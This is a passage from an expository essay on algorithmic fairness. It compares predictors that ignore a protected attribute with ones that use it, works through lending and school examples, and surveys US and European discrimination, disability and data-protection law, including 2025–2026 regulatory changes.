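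The theorem doesn't cover blind policies, and a blind policy can avoid being dominated. Suppose a college admits everyone above a certain test score, and higher scores mean a better chance of graduating in both groups. At the cut-off, 70 per cent of applicants from the under-represented group would graduate, compared with 80 per cent of the others. A committee member with λ = 0.1 would choose exactly this policy, so no alternative is better for everyone.

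At the school with 200 support places, the blind policy of drawing lots reaches fewer than half as many of the pupils who need help as the aware model does. Only someone who gave extra weight to pupils without a disability, or who valued the lottery for its own sake, would prefer the blind policy.

### Equalising results without using the attribute

In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) examine when a fairness rule makes groups worse off. They consider demographic parity and two rules that equalise error rates, and assume that the institution making the decisions knows the true probabilities and loses as little as possible in satisfying the rule. If the institution can use the protected attribute, the rule never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions and never raises the other group's. If it can't, both groups' rates may fall or both may rise.

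Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group, and lends to anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Their features divide them into three types, and within each type, members of both groups are equally likely to repay:

| Type | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 60 | 20 | 55% |
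| Type 2 | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Type 3 | 20 | 60 | 10% |

With no fairness rule, the bank lends to types 1 and 2, so 80 advantaged and 40 disadvantaged applicants get loans. If the bank must satisfy demographic parity without using group membership, its cheapest option is to turn down everyone of type 1, because loans to type 1 are barely profitable and most loans to type 3 would fail. Each group then gets only 20 loans. Half of the disadvantaged borrowers lose their loans because their features resemble those of the advantaged group. Yang and colleagues call such people "masked" candidates.

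If the bank could use group membership, it would instead turn down 40 of the 60 advantaged applicants of type 1. Each group would get 40 loans, so the disadvantaged group would neither gain nor lose.

Both groups can also gain. If type 1 had a 90 per cent chance of repaying and type 3 a 45 per cent chance, the cheapest way to satisfy the rule without using group membership would be to lend to everyone. A bank that could use group membership would lend to 40 more applicants from the disadvantaged group, so that each group received 80 loans. The share of disadvantaged borrowers who repay would fall from 90 to 67.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues warn that more defaults could damage people's credit scores and make the whole group seem riskier.

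The theorem shows a risk for institutions that must equalise results without considering the attribute when they decide, such as those that use it only in training. It doesn't show that a blind predictor is worse for a group than an aware one, because it compares decisions with and without a fairness rule.

### Objections to the test

A group can gain on average while some of its members lose. In the sleep apnoea data, the aware model's error rate is about 1.2 percentage points lower for women as a whole but higher for women over 60. An institution can reduce this problem by applying the test to the smallest groups its data support and by letting people choose whether to disclose the attribute. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that if both of their conditions hold, people get the best expected accuracy by reporting their group truthfully. Some individuals will still get wrong predictions,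 as they would from a blind model.

Another objection, drawing on Eidelson's account, is that even an accurate generalisation can fail to treat someone as an individual. A man might feel insulted if a bank refused him a loan because he is a man without children, even though a blind bank would also have refused him. Blind predictions are generalisations too, so the objection doesn't apply only to aware models, and blind predictions can hold women to a stricter standard than men, as the COMPAS scores did. But this doesn't remove the insult to the man, which the welfare test counts only if it makes him worse off. The bank could avoid relying on sex by collecting better evidence about each applicant, such as actual working hours.

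Labels can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel worry that medical scores which use race could encourage false ideas about inherent differences between races, and that using sex to predict reoffending could reduce trust in the courts. The welfare test can include these harms. In the earlier example where extra teaching costs 1 unit per pupil, the aware model's net gain was 150 units higher than the blind model's. The aware model is therefore better overall only if the label harms the 100 pupils with a disability by less than 1.5 units each on average. In diabetes screening, where ignoring race does most patients very little harm, even a small loss of trust could justify leaving it out.

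Whether someone is "better off" also depends on the baseline. Ben-Porat and colleagues compare each rule with what the bank would do if free to maximise profit, but the baseline could also be the blind model or no model at all. The baseline affects whether we call a difference a harm or a missed benefit, but not the size of the difference between the blind and aware models. A larger risk is that the comparison leaves out a better option. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the school's aware model finds more of the pupils who will have difficulties than the blind model does, but the further screening test described earlier would find far more than either.

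People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In another example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, a bank lends to 200 of 300 people in group A and 100 of 300 in group B. The regulator assumes that a loan benefits only borrowers who repay, and requires the bank to lend to the same share of people who would repay in each group. The bank already lends to all such people in group B, but to only six sevenths of them in group A. Its cheapest way to comply is to refuse about 14 of the 100 borrowers in group B. If everyone benefits equally from a loan, the rule harms group B, which was already worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a rule which equalises welfare can't harm the worse-off group if the regulator correctly identifies that group, even if it misjudges how much a loan is worth to each person.

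## What discrimination law requires: ignoring the attribute or taking it into account

Discrimination law contains two ideas of equality. The first is that institutions must not treat people differently because of a protected attribute, which is close to fairness through unawareness. The second is that institutions must treat people differently when their situations differ. A predictor that ignores the attribute can't do this if it has no data on the difference. The first idea dominates the law on race, while the second is strongest in the law on disability. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* argues that disability needs its own approach to fairness in AI because equality law and data protection law both treat it differently from other attributes.

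### Different treatment and unequal results

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids a bank to mark applicants down for their ethnicity. Disparate impact arises when a practice that doesn't refer to the attribute disadvantages one group without sufficient reason. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

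Accurate statistics don't necessarily excuse disparate treatment. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay almost 15 per cent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but found the practice unlawful, because the law protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man.

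Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black than white candidates, and the company couldn't show that the requirements had anything to do with performance. The Supreme Court found a breach of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, without requiring proof of a discriminatory motive. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim has three steps:

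1. The candidates show that a particular practice puts their group at a disadvantage.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If it succeeds, the candidates can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparity.

An employer with a blind model normally avoids disparate treatment, unless it chose the features in order to exclude a group. It can still be liable for disparate impact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that demographic parity resembles disparate impact, but unequal selection rates are only the first step in proving it. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disadvantage. If a model selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio is three fifths,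 so the employer would probably have to justify using the model. The third step, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, matters when several models are about equally accurate, as in the research by Höltgen and Oliver, because one of them may produce a smaller gap.

An employer that corrects an unequal result may commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to use different cut-offs on job tests for different races or sexes, so the group thresholds that Lipton and colleagues recommend would be unlawful for such tests. In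 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

### Accuracy as a reason to use sex

A European directive of 2004 required insurers to charge men and women equal premiums, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged it. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception, effective 21 December 2012.

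The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, so an exception with no end date defeated the directive's purpose. It didn't dispute the statistics, and its reasoning doesn't establish that accuracy can never justify unequal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, went further and argued that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for factors that are harder to measure, such as occupation, diet and smoking.

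Insurers may still use features correlated with sex. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission wrote that such a feature must be a true risk factor in its own right, and gave engine size in car insurance as an example. In the earlier example of a blind insurance model, the type of car would fail this test because it affected the price only by indicating the driver's sex.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted sex as an input to a risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the tool's use of sex violated his right to due process. The court replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex could misclassify both. In the court's view,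 using sex to make the score more accurate served both defendants and the justice system, and had no discriminatory purpose.

The Florida COMPAS scores described earlier support the court's point about misclassification. But correcting the error benefits defendants unevenly, because it raises the scores of men, such as Loomis. The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required the report to warn them of the tool's weaknesses.

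The two rulings differ partly because the courts had different claims to decide. Test-Achats relied on a right to equal treatment. Loomis made no claim under the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the American Constitution that restricts official distinctions by sex. The court might have ruled differently on such a claim. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 per cent of women. The Supreme Court held that this difference did not justify the rule, even though men were 11 times as likely to be arrested.

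### The duty to treat different cases differently

The best-known statement of the second idea of equality is *Thlimmenos v. Greece*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2000. Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone to prison for refusing on religious grounds to wear a military uniform. He later came second out of 60 candidates in an exam for 12 chartered accountant posts. The authorities rejected him because the profession excluded anyone convicted of a serious crime.

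The rule was the same for everyone and did not mention religion, but the Court still found discrimination. It held that states also discriminate when they treat people in significantly different situations the same way without good reason. A conviction may suggest dishonesty in most candidates, but this man's conviction reflected only his religious beliefs. A model that ignores religion but uses criminal convictions would make the same mistake, because it would give his conviction the same weight as a fraudster's.

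The Court has applied similar reasoning to schools. In *G.L. v. Italy* (2020), an autistic girl who couldn't speak had gone without specialised support for her first two years of primary school, although Italian law entitled her to it. The government blamed a lack of money. The Court found discrimination, partly because the authorities hadn't shown that budget cuts affected other pupils as much as disabled ones.

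American disability law can require employers and schools to take a person's disability into account. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer must make reasonable accommodations in a job or selection process for the known limitations of a qualified person with a disability, unless this would cause undue hardship. Public schools have similar duties under the same Act and under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers institutions that receive federal money.

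*A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) shows why equal treatment may not be enough. A girl with severe epilepsy had so many seizures in the morning that she couldn't attend school before noon. Her Minnesota school district refused to teach her in the evening, so she had 4.25 hours of teaching a day, while other pupils had 6.5. Lower courts rejected her claim because she hadn't proved bad faith or gross misjudgement by the school. The Supreme Court unanimously held that pupils don't have to meet this higher standard, and sent the case back.

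Britain's Equality Act 2010 has two rules specific to disability. The first requires an institution to make reasonable adjustments when its practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Schools owe this duty to disabled pupils in general, so they should plan for likely needs instead of waiting for a request. The second rule, on discrimination arising from disability, forbids an institution to treat a person unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, such as slow reading or frequent absence. The institution has a defence if the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, or if it didn't know of the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know.

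In both countries, people without a disability generally can't complain that an institution treated disabled people better, but white applicants can complain of worse treatment because of their race, as the New Haven firefighters did. A bank that gave one ethnic group an advantage would therefore run a legal risk that a school doesn't run when it gives extra help to disabled pupils.

### What a blind predictor would excuse at the school

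In the example of the 1,000 pupils, the blind model can leave 50 pupils who have a recorded disability without the help they need. The school could answer a claim of disparate treatment by showing that the model had no data on disability, but this wouldn't answer a claim that it had failed to support these pupils.

The "child find" duty in the American Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires states to make sure that public schools identify, locate and evaluate all children with disabilities who need special education. This includes children whom a school has reason to suspect of having a disability, even if they are advancing from grade to grade. The duty therefore covers many pupils with undiagnosed conditions, whom both the blind and the aware model would miss.

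A school may still use a blind predictor as a first step, because child find doesn't prescribe a statistical method. It could combine the model with referrals from parents and teachers, but it couldn't treat a predicted risk of 14 per cent as a reason to ignore other signs of a disability. In 2011 the federal Education Department told states that schools must not use programmes of gradually increasing support to delay or deny an evaluation. The same reasoning should apply to a low risk score. Federal rules also forbid schools to rely on a single measure to decide whether a child has a disability.

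A school district that overlooks a child's disability may have to pay for private schooling. In *Forest Grove School District v. T.A.* (2009), a district had found a boy ineligible for special education. After a specialist diagnosed an attention disorder, his parents moved him to a private school. The Supreme Court held that parents can seek reimbursement in such cases even if the child never received special education from the district. Otherwise, a district that provided no help would be better off than one that provided too little.

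These duties don't entitle every pupil at high risk to extra teaching, since many have no disability, and a child with a disability may not need special education. In the example, 90 of the 140 pupils who will have difficulties have no recorded disability, and at least some of them would have no claim under disability law. The duty to accommodate also requires only what is reasonable.

The blind model is harder to defend when the school uses it to keep pupils out of a demanding course. In the earlier example, where the test was not adjusted, the model overstated the risk of pupils with a visual impairment. A British pupil excluded for this reason could argue that the disability caused the low score and that the school should have adjusted the test. The school would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the disability if its own records showed it, even if it had kept that information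 from the model. American rules under Section 504 likewise require schools evaluating pupils for special education to choose tests that measure ability rather than the effects of impaired sight or hearing.

Using disability in the model could also be unlawful. If a British school excluded all 100 pupils with a recorded disability because of that status, this would be direct discrimination, which the school couldn't justify however accurate the model was. The school could lawfully use the same model to offer extra teaching, because pupils without a disability can't object to more favourable treatment of those who have one. So the law distinguishes supportive from exclusionary decisions here, as the welfare test does, but it concerns the treatment of individuals rather than a group's average welfare.

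### American changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the American government has sharply reduced its enforcement against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The main changes so far concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most American schools, universities and hospitals.

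Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, but federal regulations had long extended it to practices with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals couldn't sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The Justice Department removed its provisions on discriminatory effects on 10 December 2025, in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2025). The Education Department did the same on 24 July 2026, in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026). HHS, the federal health department, had announced its own change the day before.

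The government argues that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to take race into account. *Ricci* suggests the danger is real, since New Haven discarded an exam for fear of such liability. But the U.S. Department of Education overstates the case when it says that demographic data alone could establish a violation. Under the test agencies usually applied, a school could still defend a practice by showing a sound educational reason for it.

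If a college now used a model like the blind course model in Virginia, which would have left some Black students without help, the Education Department would act only on evidence of intentional discrimination. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of such evidence, but they are rarely sufficient on their own. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent requires an official to have chosen a policy because of its harm to a group, and that knowing of the harm is not enough. A college could therefore learn that its model leaves some Black students without help and keep using it without intending to discriminate.

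Other laws on unequal results remain in force. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) point out in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* that Title VII and state civil rights laws still apply, and they expect opponents to challenge the Education Department's rule in court. The Fair Housing Act also still recognises disparate impact, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). Since that Act covers home loans, a mortgage lender can't assume that leaving ethnicity out of a model makes it lawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to dropping its decades-old guidelines for employers. That would remove advice on how to comply with Title VII, but only Congress can remove the three-step test from Title VII.

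The Title VI changes don't reduce the duties owed to disabled pupils, because Title VI doesn't cover disability. The Education Department also withdrew some old guidelines on vocational education, along with cross-references to them in its disability regulations. *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (Federal Register, 2026) states that institutions' obligations are unchanged. American colleges that ignore race now have more protection from federal enforcement than before, but schools that ignore disability do not.

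### Permission to hold the data

Privacy law may stop an institution from holding the data it needs to check a blind model for unequal results. European data protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include ethnic origin and health, which covers most information about disability, but not sex. An insurer can therefore test its prices for differences between men and women more easily than a school can test its predictions for pupils with a disability.

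The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. One example in the regulation is risk scores for people who apply for public permits, where bias could cut some groups off from services.

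Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the institution must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough.
- Technical measures protect the data and limit their reuse, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The institution deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
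- Its records explain why it needed these data.

A school could use the exception to find out whether its model underestimates the risk for pupils with a disability, and then correct the model, perhaps by adding a better reading test. The exception would probably not allow the school to use each new pupil's disability as an input to the model, since it covers only work on bias and requires the school to delete the data afterwards. To use an aware predictor, the school would need another legal basis, such as a national law on special education. The ban on access by other parties also makes it difficult to give the data to an outside auditor.

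Article 4a permits these checks but doesn't require most institutions to carry them out. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, and the list of such systems includes credit scoring and several uses in education. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the rules for systems on this list apply from 2 December 2027. Providers may use the exception before then to prepare.

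In the United States, the federal regulation *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools for decisions about patients that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule also covers tools that don't use AI, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas and calculators as examples.

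In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the regulation that contains the rule on decision tools, but not the rule itself. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which all concern gender identity, and confirms that the rest remains in force.

The regulation doesn't forbid a hospital to use race in a risk score, but it requires hospitals to identify and reduce risks of discrimination only in tools that use a protected attribute as an input. If a diabetes calculator ignores race and underestimates Asian patients' risk, the hospital has no specific duty to look for the error, though the regulation's general ban on discrimination through such tools still applies.
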